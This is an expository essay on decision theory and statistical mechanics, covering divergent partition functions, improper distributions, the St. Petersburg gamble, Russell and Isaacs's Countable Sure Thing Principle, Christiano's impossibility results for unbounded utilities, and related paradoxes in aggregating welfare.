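Not every utility function on this list has a critical temperature. If outcome n has utility −n, the total is finite for every positive β. If it has utility −ln(1 + ln n), the utilities still fall without limit, but so slowly that the total is infinite for every β. Whether the total is finite depends on how quickly the number of outcomes with utility above −t grows with t. This count is about t for −n, about exp(t) for −ln n, and about exp(exp(t) − 1) for −ln(1 + ln n). If the count grows like exp(c × t), the critical value of β is c, and if it grows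 faster than every such exponential, the total is infinite for every β.

A finite Z(β) also restricts the chooser's preferences. If every base weight is 1, each outcome with utility m or higher has a weight of at least exp(β × m), so there can be at most Z(β)/exp(β × m) such outcomes. When Z(β) is finite, only finitely many outcomes therefore reach any given utility level. This means that some outcome must be the best, possibly tied with others, and since the list is infinite, the utilities must tend to minus infinity. A chooser who can always find something better, or who finds infinitely many outcomes equally good, has no preference distribution with these base weights.

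Replacing the exponential with another formula would not help. Under any rule that gives equally good outcomes equal probabilities and better outcomes higher ones, every outcome at least as good as one with probability p has a probability of at least p. If p is positive and there are infinitely many such outcomes, their probabilities sum to infinity.

### The condition missing from Ortega and Braun's theorem

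Ortega and Braun (2009) state a theorem that conflicts with these examples. They conclude that if the set of outcomes is countable and the utilities are bounded above, then for every positive β there is a probability distribution whose logarithm equals β × u(x) plus a constant, and that this distribution ranks the outcomes in the same order as their utilities.

The constant is −ln Z(β). To prove that the probabilities add up to one, Ortega and Braun divide the sum of the weights by Z(β) and obtain Z(β)/Z(β) = 1. This step works only if Z(β) is finite. If every whole number has utility 0, the utilities satisfy the theorem's assumption, but Z(β)/Z(β) is infinity divided by infinity and the constant is minus infinity. No other constant would work either, because equal probabilities on all the whole numbers add up to zero or to infinity. The utilities −ln n also satisfy the assumption, but the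 theorem's conclusion is true for them when β is 2 and false when β is 1.

One can fix this by assuming finitely many outcomes, as Ortega and Braun did a year later, or by assuming that Z(β) is finite. The second assumption makes the upper bound on utility redundant, because when Z(β) is finite and the base weights are equal, some outcome must have the highest utility.

A third option is to use base weights that add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, starts from such a base distribution and notes that the partition function is then finite whenever the reward has an upper bound. If no utility exceeds a, no exponential exceeds exp(β × a), so their weighted average doesn't either. But the theorem's claim about order no longer holds. With base weights of 1/2^n and every utility 0, the preference distribution is the base distribution, so outcome 1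 is twice as probable as outcome 2 even though the chooser is indifferent between them.

This problem arises only when converting utilities to probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2011) instead derive utilities from probabilities, which already sum to one. But their claim that very high temperatures spread the probability evenly holds only for a finite list of outcomes, because an infinite list has no uniform distribution.

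### Utilities that rise too fast

If outcome n has a base weight of 1/2^n, the weights add up to one, so the partition function can diverge only when the utility function is unbounded. The table compares four utility functions. Expected utility here means the average utility under the base distribution.

| Utility of outcome n | Expected utility | Z(β) for positive β |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | finite only if β is below ln 2, about 0.693 |
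| n² | 6 | always infinite |
| −2^n | −∞ | always finite |
| 2^n | ∞ | always infinite |

If the utility is n, the weight of outcome n is exp(β × n)/2^n, which is the n-th power of exp(β)/2. At β = 0.5 this ratio is 0.82 and the partition function Z is 4.69. At β = ln 2 the ratio is 1, so every outcome has a weight of 1 and Z is infinite. The unit matters here too, because doubling every utility to 2n makes Z infinite at β = 0.5 without changing the preferences.

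If the utility is n², the partition function diverges whatever the unit or temperature. The weight of outcome n is exp(β × n² − 0.693 × n), and for any positive β, however small, the squared term eventually outgrows the linear one. At β = 0.01 the weights shrink at first. The running total is about 1.07 after fifty outcomes and has hardly changed since the tenth, so someone who added up only those fifty terms would probably conclude that the series had converged. But from the seventieth outcome on, every weight is above 1, and the weight of the hundredth is about 21 trillion.

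Yet the expected utility of n² is only 6. It is finite because 2^n grows much faster than n², so the sum of n²/2^n converges. A finite partition function requires high utilities to be exponentially rare. Under the base distribution, the probability of a utility of t or more can be at most Z(β) × exp(−β × t). For the utilities n², that probability falls roughly like 2^(−√t), which is slower than any exponential in t, so these utilities have a heavy upper tail.

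The utilities −2^n show the opposite combination. Their expected utility is −1 − 1 − 1 − …, or minus infinity, because each outcome is twice as bad as the one before and half as probable. The exponential turns each utility into a number between 0 and 1, so no outcome contributes more than its base weight to the partition function. At β = 1, the preference distribution gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.94 and almost all the rest to outcome 2.

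A finite partition function and a finite expected utility are different conditions, because the exponential maps very negative utilities to values near zero but makes large positive ones even larger. Since exp(x) is always greater than x, a finite partition function guarantees that the expected utility is not plus infinity, though it does not rule out minus infinity.

When the base weights add up to one, an upper bound on utility is therefore enough to keep the partition function finite, but it is not necessary. The utilities n have no upper bound, yet their partition function is finite for small β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point about training AI models, where the base distribution is the probability that a reference model gives to each possible response, and reward replaces utility.

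Since the base weights are a choice, we could also make them smaller. With base weights proportional to exp(−n²), the utilities n² have a finite partition function whenever β is below 1. In general, whether the partition function of a utility function on a list of outcomes diverges depends on the base measure.

Z diverges below the critical temperature when the base weights add up to one, and above it when infinitely many outcomes have a base weight of 1. In the first case, if Z is finite at some β, it is also finite at every smaller positive β, because exp(β × u) at the smaller β is never more than 1 plus its value at the larger β. In the second case, if Z is finite at some β, all but finitely many of the utilities must be negative. A larger β shrinks the weights of those outcomes further, so Z is also finite at every larger β.

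Both limits can apply to the same chooser. Suppose the possible outcomes form two lists. On the first, outcome n has a base weight of 1 and utility −ln n, so the sum over that list converges only if β is above 1. On the second, outcome n has a base weight of exp(−2n) and utility n, so the sum converges only if β is below 2. The partition function adds the two sums, so it is finite only when β is between 1 and 2. If the base weights on the second list were exp(−n) instead, β would have to be above 1 and below 1, so no temperature would give a preference distribution.

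### The hydrogen atom

Physicists have known since the early days of quantum theory that the hydrogen atom has too many outcomes. Here the outcomes are the atom's states, and low energy corresponds to high utility. Level n lies 13.6 × (1 − 1/n²) electronvolts above the lowest level and contains 2n² states, so there are infinitely many states within 13.6 electronvolts of the lowest level. Dognini (2025) explains in *Generalized Boltzmann-Gibbs Distributions and the Electronic Partition Function Paradox* that the partition function of an atom alone in space is infinite at every temperature.

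The standard approximation counts only the lowest level in the partition function, which works well for levels near the bottom. *Renormalisation of Hydrogen Partition Function and Saha Ionisation Equation* (Savvidy and Zhang, 2026) applies it to hydrogen gas at 6,000 degrees, roughly the temperature of the Sun's visible surface. The approximation places about 4 atoms in 100 million on level 100 and nearly 4 in 100 on level 100,000. Level 600,000 alone would hold more atoms than the gas contains.

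Dognini keeps only the first N levels, fixes the atom's average energy and then lets N grow. The temperature that produces this average falls to zero. With an average of 3.4 electronvolts, the lowest level still has three quarters of the probability. The remaining quarter moves to higher and higher levels, so in the limit each level above the lowest has probability zero.

Physics can provide a reason to stop the sum at some level. Enrico Fermi used a rule he credited to Herzfeld, which leaves out every level whose orbit is wider than the average distance between particles. Preferences have no such built-in cut-off.

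Savvidy and Zhang keep all the levels and subtract from each weight the part that makes the sum diverge. The remaining weights have a finite sum, but their logarithms no longer change in proportion to energy. If someone did the same to a utility function, minimizing expected code length would no longer be equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

### Kokotajlo's question and Wentworth's answer

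In a comment on Wentworth's post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that many typical utility functions have no upper limit. Someone who values paperclips, for example, might always want more of them. Code lengths can't be negative, so an outcome with the shortest code would have to be the best one, but a utility function with no upper limit has no best outcome.

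Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it, so optimization can save more bits. This is true of each finite world with its own code, but Kokotajlo's difficulty concerns a single code for every number of paperclips.

Another commenter, Sonata Green, showed why there is no such code. Suppose the code for zero paperclips has 100 symbols and every additional paperclip makes the code shorter. Lengths must be whole numbers, so by the 101st paperclip no shorter length is left. Fractional average lengths do not help, because at most 2^L outcomes can have a probability above 1/2^L, so at most 2^L can have a code shorter than L bits.

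Wentworth agreed that the distribution may not exist and proposed doing without it. He noted that the total can be infinite even when utilities are bounded, for example if every number of paperclips has utility 1. His solution is to start with a finite list and let it grow.

Suppose there can be at most N − 1 paperclips, x paperclips have utility x, and β is ln 2, so x paperclips have weight 2^x. The weights sum to 2^N − 1, so the code length for x paperclips is log2(2^N − 1) − x bits, which is very nearly N − x.

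| Paperclips | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 bits | 17 bits | 97 bits |
| 5 | 5 bits | 15 bits | 95 bits |

As N increases, the code lengths for three and five paperclips both grow without limit, but the code for three is always 2 bits longer. The part that grows, log2(2^N − 1), is the same for every number of paperclips. Wentworth subtracts it, which leaves a relative code length of −x bits for x paperclips. This amounts to keeping the weights 1, 2, 4, … without dividing them by their total, and such a set of weights is called an improper distribution.

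The same subtraction works for gambles. For any given N, their expected code lengths all contain the same ln Z, so it cancels before N grows. For example, three paperclips for certain have an expected utility of 3, and an even chance of none or ten has an expected utility of 5. With N = 20, their expected code lengths are 17 and 15 bits, and the difference remains 2 bits for every larger N.

Comparing gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes requires truncating the gambles as well as the distribution. Suppose someone receives n paperclips with probability 1/2^n, which gives an expected utility of 2. The truncated distribution gives probability zero to N or more paperclips, so this gamble has an infinite expected code length for every N. If the gamble is also cut off at N, the part removed contributes less and less as N grows, because the expected utility is finite, and the relative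 expected code length approaches −2 bits. This is worse than the −3 bits for receiving three paperclips with certainty, which matches the ranking by expected utility. If the expected utilities being compared are infinite, as in the St. Petersburg gamble, their difference is undefined.

Wentworth's reply is therefore correct about choices between gambles with finite expected utility. But without the constant, the relative code length of an outcome is just −β × u(x), its utility with the sign reversed and a different unit. In an infinite world, then, the code lengths only restate the utilities, whereas in a finite world they describe a code that someone could write down. Leon Lang, who later reviewed the post, observed that its main argument implicitly assumes a finite world.

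### What an improper distribution does not provide

Wentworth defends improper distributions by saying that they sometimes arise in Bayesian statistics, where people usually know how to handle them. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a distribution representing their beliefs before seeing the data. They multiply it by the probability of the data under each hypothesis and normalize the result. A prior that treats every possible value of an unknown quantity equally is often improper. According to *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017), an improper prior does no harm as long as the total after the multiplication is finite and not zero.

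The data can thus turn an improper prior into a proper distribution. An improper preference distribution can't be fixed this way, because the chooser's preferences don't depend on data yet to arrive. As with an improper prior, though, we can restrict attention to part of the list. If the number of paperclips must be either three or five, the weights 8 and 32 become the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

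Even in statistics, a proper distribution can give a poor estimate. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, discuss a prior with weights exp(a × θ) for an unknown number θ, the same form as the weights for paperclips. After one measurement x with a standard error of 1, the distribution for θ is proper and centred at x + a. The estimate x + a has an average squared error of 1 + a², whatever θ is, compared with 1 for x itself. They note that a proper prior can lead to the same estimate if the penalty for errors also changes, so they do not blame the improper prior alone.

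The idea of a growing list is mathematically sound. *Approximation of improper priors* (Bioche and Druilhet, 2013) proves that every improper distribution is a limit of proper ones, in the sense that if each proper distribution is multiplied by a suitable constant, the rescaled probability of every outcome approaches its improper weight. The limit is unique up to a constant factor. But the paper also proves that the multipliers must grow to infinity and that the probability of every finite set of outcomes must shrink to zero. In the paperclip example, the probability of fewer than 50 paperclips is 1 when N is 50 and about one in a million when N is 70.

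The weights therefore do not determine where the probability goes. Suppose again that all whole numbers are equally good. Truncating the list at N puts about half the probability on odd numbers. Taking the first 2N odd numbers and the first N even ones instead puts 2/3 of it there. As N grows, both lists eventually include every whole number, and both lead to the same improper distribution with equal weights. That distribution fixes the relative probability of any two numbers but not the probability of getting an odd one.

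This also affects the walker whose outcomes each include an irrelevant whole number. For any particular number, walking free has 2.72 times the weight of carrying the umbrella when β is 1. Summed over all the numbers, both weights are infinite, so dividing one by the other does not give the odds. Lindqvist and Taraldsen trace a paradox in Bayesian statistics to this kind of mistake. Two calculations start from the same improper prior and look equally reasonable, but they produce different distributions for the ratio between two rates. Both are invalid because they condition on quantities whose values have infinite weight.

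Constants that cancel in one calculation may not cancel in another. Bioche and Druilhet consider a quantity that is exactly zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise follows a bell curve around zero. Suppose a measurement with a standard error of 1 gives zero. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1,000, the probability that the quantity is exactly zero rises to 0.999, and it approaches 1 as the curve gets wider. Replacing the curve from the start with an improper distribution that gives every value a weight of 1 yields 0.285, while a weight of 2 yields 0.166, although both weights represent the same improper distribution. Wentworth's comparison of gambles avoids this problem because every gamble has the same constant.

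Accepting an improper preference distribution means giving up three things that a proper one offers. One is the absolute length of a code. Wentworth compares the infinite constant to the one for real numbers, since writing down an exact length in metres also takes infinitely many bits. But if the lengths have a proper distribution, recording them to the nearest millimetre makes the code finite. Rounding the number of paperclips to the nearest thousand would still leave infinitely many possible numbers, with an infinite total weight.

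Nobody can draw a random sample from an improper distribution either, although a computer program may appear to do so. A common sampling method moves from outcome to outcome and needs only the ratio between two weights at each step. In the paperclip example, such a program might propose adding or removing one paperclip with equal probability, always accept an increase, and accept a decrease half the time. It would run without an error, but the number of paperclips would rise by an average of one every four steps and never settle.

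The failure can be harder to notice. Lindqvist and Taraldsen describe two unknown numbers of which only the sum has been measured, and they give equal, improper prior weight to all their values. A program draws each number in turn from a proper distribution that depends on the other. The two numbers drift without limit while their sum stays close to the measured value. The output would look almost the same with proper but very broad priors, so running the program does not reveal whether the joint distribution exists.

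An active inference agent also cannot use an improper distribution as its target. With equal base weights, the KL divergence it tries to minimize is ln Z(β) − β × expected utility − entropy. If Z(β) is infinite, this divergence is infinite for every gamble with finite expected utility and entropy. Dropping ln Z(β) makes such gambles comparable again, but none of them minimizes the remaining expression. Among gambles on the first N outcomes, its minimum is −ln Z_N, where Z_N is the partition function for those outcomes, and this minimum falls without limit as N grows. If all the outcomes are equally good, spreading the probability more widely always lowers the expression. In the paperclip example, the minimizing gamble for each N puts about half the probability on N − 1 paperclips, the largest number available, so it changes whenever N increases.

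## The St. Petersburg gamble and unbounded utility

Unbounded utility also causes trouble in ordinary choices among gambles, even for someone who never turns utilities into a preference distribution and so doesn't have to calculate a partition function. The simplest example is the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^n with probability 1/2^n.

### A gamble without a fair price

Russell and Isaacs imagine a woman called Lin, who always values two dollars twice as much as one. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected payoff. She also respects dominance, so she prefers any gamble that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. A St. Petersburg ticket is then worth more to her than any finite sum of money, because it dominates every shortened version of the game.

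The ticket is worth less than an infinite amount. Suppose Lin owns a painting that she values above every finite sum. If she swapped it for the ticket, she would end up with a finite sum however the coin landed. She is sure to do better by keeping the painting, so the ticket is worth less to her. Anything she could offer for the ticket is either too little, because it is no better than some finite sum, or too much, because it is better than every finite sum.

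Nothing we could add to the list of things Lin could own would be worth exactly as much as the ticket. By contrast, a bet that pays one dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to her. No coin has that value, but we could add an imaginary one that does without changing any of her preferences. Russell and Isaacs call the requirement that such additions always be possible the Extended Outcome Principle, and Lin's preferences violate it.

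This also rules out a common approach to decision theory, which gives each outcome a utility and then combines utilities and probabilities into a utility for each gamble. If the ticket had a utility, an outcome with the same utility would be its fair price. No number can be the ticket's utility, whether real, infinite or more exotic. Saying that the ticket has infinite expected utility therefore means only that it is better than every finite sum, and an infinitely good outcome would be better than the ticket.

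### Exchanging one ticket for another

Lin's preferences can also lose her money. Suppose she has a St. Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger across town offers to exchange it for ticket B, which is for the same game played with a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip costs $50, so Lin has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go and trade | B + $50 |
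| Go and keep A | A − $50 |

The two tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so Lin prefers B + $50 to A and sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the other coin first landed heads on the fourth flip. Ticket B is now worth $16, and the whole offer is worth $116. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

Whatever B paid, the amount would be finite, so Lin would keep A. She therefore follows the third plan, which is sure to leave her $50 worse off than the first. Decision theorists call such a plan a dominated strategy.

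Lin could avoid this loss by predicting that she will change her mind and staying at home. Russell and Isaacs describe a second case, in which foresight costs her money. The stranger will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to prevent it. During the visit, the stranger will reveal what A pays and then offer her B in return for A and $100. Lin knows she would accept, because A would by then be worth a finite sum, which is less than B − $100 would be worth. So she expects a visit to leave her with B − $100. She currently prefers A − $50, so she pays the stranger to stay away. But she could have received the visit, refused the trade and kept both A and the $50.

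A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later looks worse. In the first case, this would mean handing over ticket A for $116 while valuing it above every finite sum. Russell and Isaacs regard resolute choice as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only the initial choice of a plan.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Lin gets into trouble because her preferences after learning something conflict with the ones she had before. Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle requires the two to agree when there are finitely many things she might learn. For example, someone who would rather take the train than drive if it rains, and also if it doesn't, should prefer the train before checking the weather.

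Russell and Isaacs extend this to questions with an infinite list of possible answers. Suppose exactly one answer is true and each has a positive probability. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle then has two parts:

- If B is at least as good as A given each answer, then B is at least as good as A overall.
- If B is also better than A given at least one answer, then B is better than A overall.

The principle is stronger than dominance because it applies whenever B is at least as good a gamble as A given each answer, even if B turns out worse in some cases.

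The principle fails for two independent St. Petersburg tickets, A and B. If A's coin first lands heads on flip n, A is worth 2^n, while B is still worth more than any finite sum, so B is better. This holds for every n, so the principle implies that B is better than A. The same reasoning about B's coin implies that A is better than B, but Lin cannot prefer each ticket to the other.

Savage's axioms rule out preferences like Lin's. One axiom requires the value of a gamble to lie between the values of its possible outcomes, and Savage recognized that this conflicts with unbounded utility (Goodsell 2023, *Unbounded Utility*).

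Some philosophers treat the two tickets as a counterexample to such principles. Russell and Isaacs draw the opposite conclusion, because several standard arguments for the finite principle do not depend on the number of answers.

One of these arguments is that anyone who violates the finite principle can end up following a dominated strategy after gaining information. Lin's trip shows that the same is true of the countable principle. Questions with infinitely many answers are also quite ordinary. For example, nobody has a finite list of everything that might be outside before looking out of a window.

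Another argument is about the value of information. Under idealized conditions, someone who maximizes expected utility never has a reason to avoid free information before making a choice. People who violate the finite principle sometimes have such a reason, and so does Lin when she pays to keep the stranger away.

Suppose a friend who shares Lin's beliefs and desires has seen the result of B, but may only tell her what to do. It seems Lin should follow the friend's advice, which will be to keep A whatever the result was. But before she leaves home, she would rather commit to trading.

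Russell and Isaacs mention that some arguments for the finite principle carry over less easily, such as those based on long-run results and on sets of bets accepted at a single time.

Defenders of "time-slice" rationality reject the argument from dominated strategies because they hold that rationality applies to a person's choices at each moment, and that no rule requires choices at different times to fit together. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the stranger's porch are like the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose rationally but both end up worse off than they could have been. Russell and Isaacs answer that the time-slice view would undermine the argument for the finite principle just as much. The view therefore gives no reason to accept the finite principle and reject the countable one.

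Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne offered a different objection in 2004, which does depend on infinity. If there are infinitely many plans and each is dominated by another, choosing a dominated plan is hardly a fault. This objection doesn't apply to Lin, who has only three plans, because no plan dominates staying at home.

Russell and Isaacs's argument therefore depends on the finite principle, and it has little force against people who already reject that principle, such as those who defend certain kinds of risk aversion.

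### Which preferences are safe

Lin's trouble comes from an infinite sequence of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before. One outcome is "at least twice as good" as another if an even chance of it, with some fixed baseline otherwise, is at least as good as getting the other for certain. Russell and Isaacs call the absence of any such sequence Limitedness. They apply the condition to gambles as well as single outcomes, and show that it follows from the countable principle. Limitedness also implies the countable principle if preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy the finite principle, and depend only on the probabilities of outcomes.

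Bounded utility functions meet this condition, but so do some preferences with infinite utilities. The person who finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, for example, can rank gambles by the chance of the aquarium and use the chance of the park to break ties. Neither chance can keep doubling, because a probability cannot exceed one. A single infinitely good outcome therefore need not violate the condition, but an endless sequence of outcomes whose utilities grow without limit does, even if each utility is finite.

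The condition allows someone to care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever, but it forbids the reverse order. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and do not claim that it is intuitive.

Russell and Isaacs are also drawn to preferences that violate the condition. In an example by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it added enough years. These preferences look reasonable. But if no finite number of years is infinitely better than a dollar, someone could construct a gamble over lifespans that Methuselah would prefer to any finite lifespan, and then exploit him as the stranger exploited Lin. Russell and Isaacs say they are unsure what to think.

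### Christiano's impossibility proofs

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from weaker assumptions about preferences. The proof does not use numerical utilities, and it does not assume that preferences are transitive or that every two gambles are comparable. It has three premises:

- **Antisymmetry:** no two gambles are each better than the other.
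- **Unbounded utilities:** there is a baseline outcome and an infinite sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. An even chance of the next outcome, with the baseline otherwise, is always better than the current outcome for certain.
- **Mixture dominance:** if every gamble in a list is replaced by a better one, a random choice from the new list is better than a random choice from the old one with the same probabilities. The list may be infinite.

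Christiano calls the last premise simply "Dominance", but it is stronger than the principle that Lin respects, because it compares gambles with gambles.

The proof replaces every part of a gamble with something better and ends up with the same gamble. Outcome 0 is the baseline and has utility 0, while outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on have utilities 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The utilities only help to show why each replacement is an improvement.

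| Outcome | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | outcome 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | even chance of outcomes 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | even chance of outcomes 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/12 | even chance of outcomes 0 and 4 |
| … | half the previous one | … |

After the replacements, outcome 1 has outcome 0's old probability, 1/3. Outcome 2 has half of outcome 1's old probability, or 1/6, outcome 3 has half of outcome 2's, or 1/12, and so on. The remaining 1/3 goes to outcome 0. These are the original probabilities, so mixture dominance implies that the gamble is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

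The proof needs an infinite list of outcomes, because the last outcome on a finite list would have no better replacement. Christiano notes that the same contradiction follows if each outcome is only 0.00001 percent better than the last, rather than twice as good, since a sequence that grows by a fixed percentage also grows without limit.

The stronger version applies when there are both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes. It uses a weaker form of mixture dominance that compares gambles with a single outcome. If every gamble in a list is better than some outcome X, a random choice from the list must be better than X, and if every gamble is worse than X, the random choice must be worse too.

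Take a gamble that yields utility 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Its outcomes can be grouped in two ways:

| Grouping | Expected utility of each group |
|---|---|
| (1, −3), (9, −27), (81, −243), … | −1/3, −3, −27, … |
| (1), (−3, 9), (−27, 81), … | 1, 1, 9, … |

Within each pair, the first outcome is twice as probable as the second. The pair 1 and −3 therefore has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. Every group in the first grouping is worse than an outcome of utility 0, so the whole gamble must be worse than that outcome, but every group in the second grouping is better than it, so the whole gamble must also be better.

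Christiano also gives a version for someone willing to reject even this weaker premise. Let the utilities be 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. The terms of the expected utility are 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 + …, so the running total alternates between 1/2 and 0. If we group the outcomes in pairs starting with the first, every pair is exactly as good as utility 0, and so the whole gamble appears to be too. If we start with the second, the gamble appears to be as good as an even chance of utilities 1 and 0. To avoid choosing between these answers, one must deny that a random choice among gambles that are all exactly as good as X is itself as good as X, or reject one of the other premises about finite mixtures, transitivity or the sequence of outcomes.

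### Which premise to reject

Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utilities the easiest way to avoid the paradox. But the premise that utilities are unbounded describes what someone wants, and people may not be able to change what they want to avoid a paradox. Allowing arbitrarily bad outcomes but not arbitrarily good ones would block the stronger proof, but the first proof would still work because it can be reversed to apply to bad outcomes.

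The other obvious option is to reject mixture dominance. Someone could treat all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good, or as impossible to compare. Adding a dollar to every prize in a St. Petersburg gamble would then make it no better, and adding a 99 percent risk of a billion years of torture would be no worse than adding a 1 percent risk. Someone could instead ignore probabilities below some very small threshold. But combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold and reverse a preference, so mixture dominance would fail even for finite lists of gambles.

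If someone insists on keeping unbounded utilities, Christiano recommends the more drastic change of no longer having preferences over probability distributions. Some other way of describing uncertainty would have to replace the distributions, and Christiano does not provide one.

Several readers of the post would rather reject the assumption that such preferences must cover every infinite gamble. Some would allow each gamble only finitely many outcomes, which would rule out the gambles that lead to the contradiction. Christiano objects that a person may face infinitely many possible decisions over a lifetime, each with different outcomes, and that the choices of that person's parents affect all of them, so the parents' choices would have infinitely many possible outcomes. Another reader would keep the sure thing principle but not apply it to gambles that are worth more than any of their possible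 outcomes.

Another option is to keep only stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. This avoids the first proof because the replacements leave the gamble's probabilities unchanged, so the new gamble cannot dominate the old one. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that stochastic dominance can support many of the same choices as expected utility if the chooser is already uncertain enough about how good the options are. However, stochastic dominance leaves many gambles incomparable.

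Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and much of the orthodox theory for finite cases, and accepts the strange results for infinite ones. For example, suppose two independent St. Petersburg gambles are identical except that one pays an extra unit of utility. That one is better, but anyone who took it and learned its outcome would want to switch to the other.

Richard Jeffrey thought the problem could never arise, because nobody has a large enough bank to offer the St. Petersburg game honestly. Goodsell replies that the expected utility can be infinite even if the promise is unreliable, as long as the chance of payment does not fall too fast as the prize grows. For example, if the bank pays a prize of 2^n with probability 1/n, the expected utility is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected utility is about 1.64.

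### Adding up welfare

Gambles like these also cause conflicts between principles about the welfare of several people. In a case from Goodsell, based on one by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, Ann and Bob each receive an amount of welfare that depends on when a coin first lands heads. They receive equal amounts under the first gamble, while under the second, another fair coin determines who receives more.

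| First heads | Probability | First gamble | Total | Second gamble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip 1 | 1/2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| flip 2 | 1/4 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 and 8 | 10 |
| flip 3 | 1/8 | 8 and 8 | 16 | 2 and 16 | 18 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

The total is always 2 higher under the second gamble, so someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must prefer it. But each person has the same prospects under both gambles, with a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on.

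Goodsell's main result, first published in 2021, does not assume that welfare can be added up. It concerns a principle called Anteriority: two gambles are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing under both and, given that they exist, the same chances of each level of welfare. Anteriority conflicts with stochastic dominance if the following are also true:

- "Equally good" is a transitive relation.
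- Replacing one person with another at the same level of welfare does not change how good an outcome is.
- In at least one case, adding two people at some level of welfare makes an outcome better or worse.
- Any finite group of people from some infinite supply could exist at any levels of welfare, and the resulting outcomes could have any probabilities that add up to one.

To see the conflict, suppose God is about to press either a red or a blue button, each with probability 1/2. A coin has already determined a number n, with probability 1/2^n. If God presses the blue button, 2^n people will come into existence on Saturn. You must choose which button will create 2^n people on Jupiter. Your choice does not change any possible person's chance of existing, so Anteriority implies that both options are equally good. But it does change the probabilities for the total number of new people:

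| Button for Jupiter | 0 people | 2 people | 4 people | 8 people | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
| Blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |

The options differ only by a 1/2 chance of two people instead of none. If adding two people makes things better or worse, stochastic dominance implies that the options are not equally good. Goodsell rejects Anteriority.

Russell (2023) finds a similar conflict in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, where stochastic dominance and two principles about places are jointly inconsistent. Separability requires that the better of two local gambles stay better whatever is happening in a distant galaxy. Compensation requires that a large enough improvement in one place can make up for any loss in the other.

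The proof is easiest to follow if only the number of happy lives matters. Gamble W creates 2^n lives with probability 1/2^n and ignores an additional fair coin. Gambles X and Y use that coin as well:

| Gamble | Heads, n = 1 | Heads, n = 2 | Heads, n = 3 | Tails, n = 1 | Tails, n = 2 | Tails, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
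| X and Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each create 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. W creates one more life at each of these probabilities, so it stochastically dominates both. By Separability, W both here and in the distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there, but the two combinations always create the same number of lives.

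Russell keeps stochastic dominance, which means giving up either Separability or Compensation. If Separability fails, the right choice here can depend on distant events which that choice cannot affect. If Compensation fails, a galaxy can reach a point where no further improvement there could make up for a large loss here. This happens, for example, if total utility is a sum of bounded utilities, one for each place. Restricting Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes removes the inconsistency, but Russell finds it hard to see why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases.

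### Infinite expectations and infinite partition functions

An infinite expected utility and an infinite partition function are separate failures. The earlier utilities n² and −2^n show this when we treat their base weights of 1/2^n as the probabilities of a gamble.

If the utilities are n², no preference distribution exists at any temperature, but the gamble's expected utility is only 6. Utilities of −2^n give a preference distribution at every temperature, but the gamble becomes a St. Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes, which is worse than every outcome it can produce. Whatever the result of one copy of this game, that result is better than a second, independent copy whose result is unknown, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle fails again.

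Someone with utilities n² still faces the St. Petersburg problem. Consider a different gamble, which yields outcome 2^k with probability 1/2^k. That outcome has utility 4^k, so the expected utility is 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is infinite. A similar gamble exists for any utility function without an upper bound. If the base weights add up to one, the partition function can be infinite only when the utility function has no upper bound, so an infinite partition function implies that some St. Petersburg gamble exists, though the base distribution itself need not be such a gamble.

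Even this connection fails when all the whole numbers have equal base weights. If every outcome has utility 0, the partition function is infinite, but every gamble has an expected utility of 0, so Lin's problem cannot arise.

Changing the temperature or base measure can sometimes make a partition function finite, but it would not help Lin, because her expected utilities depend on neither. She would still travel across town, refuse the trade and lose $50.

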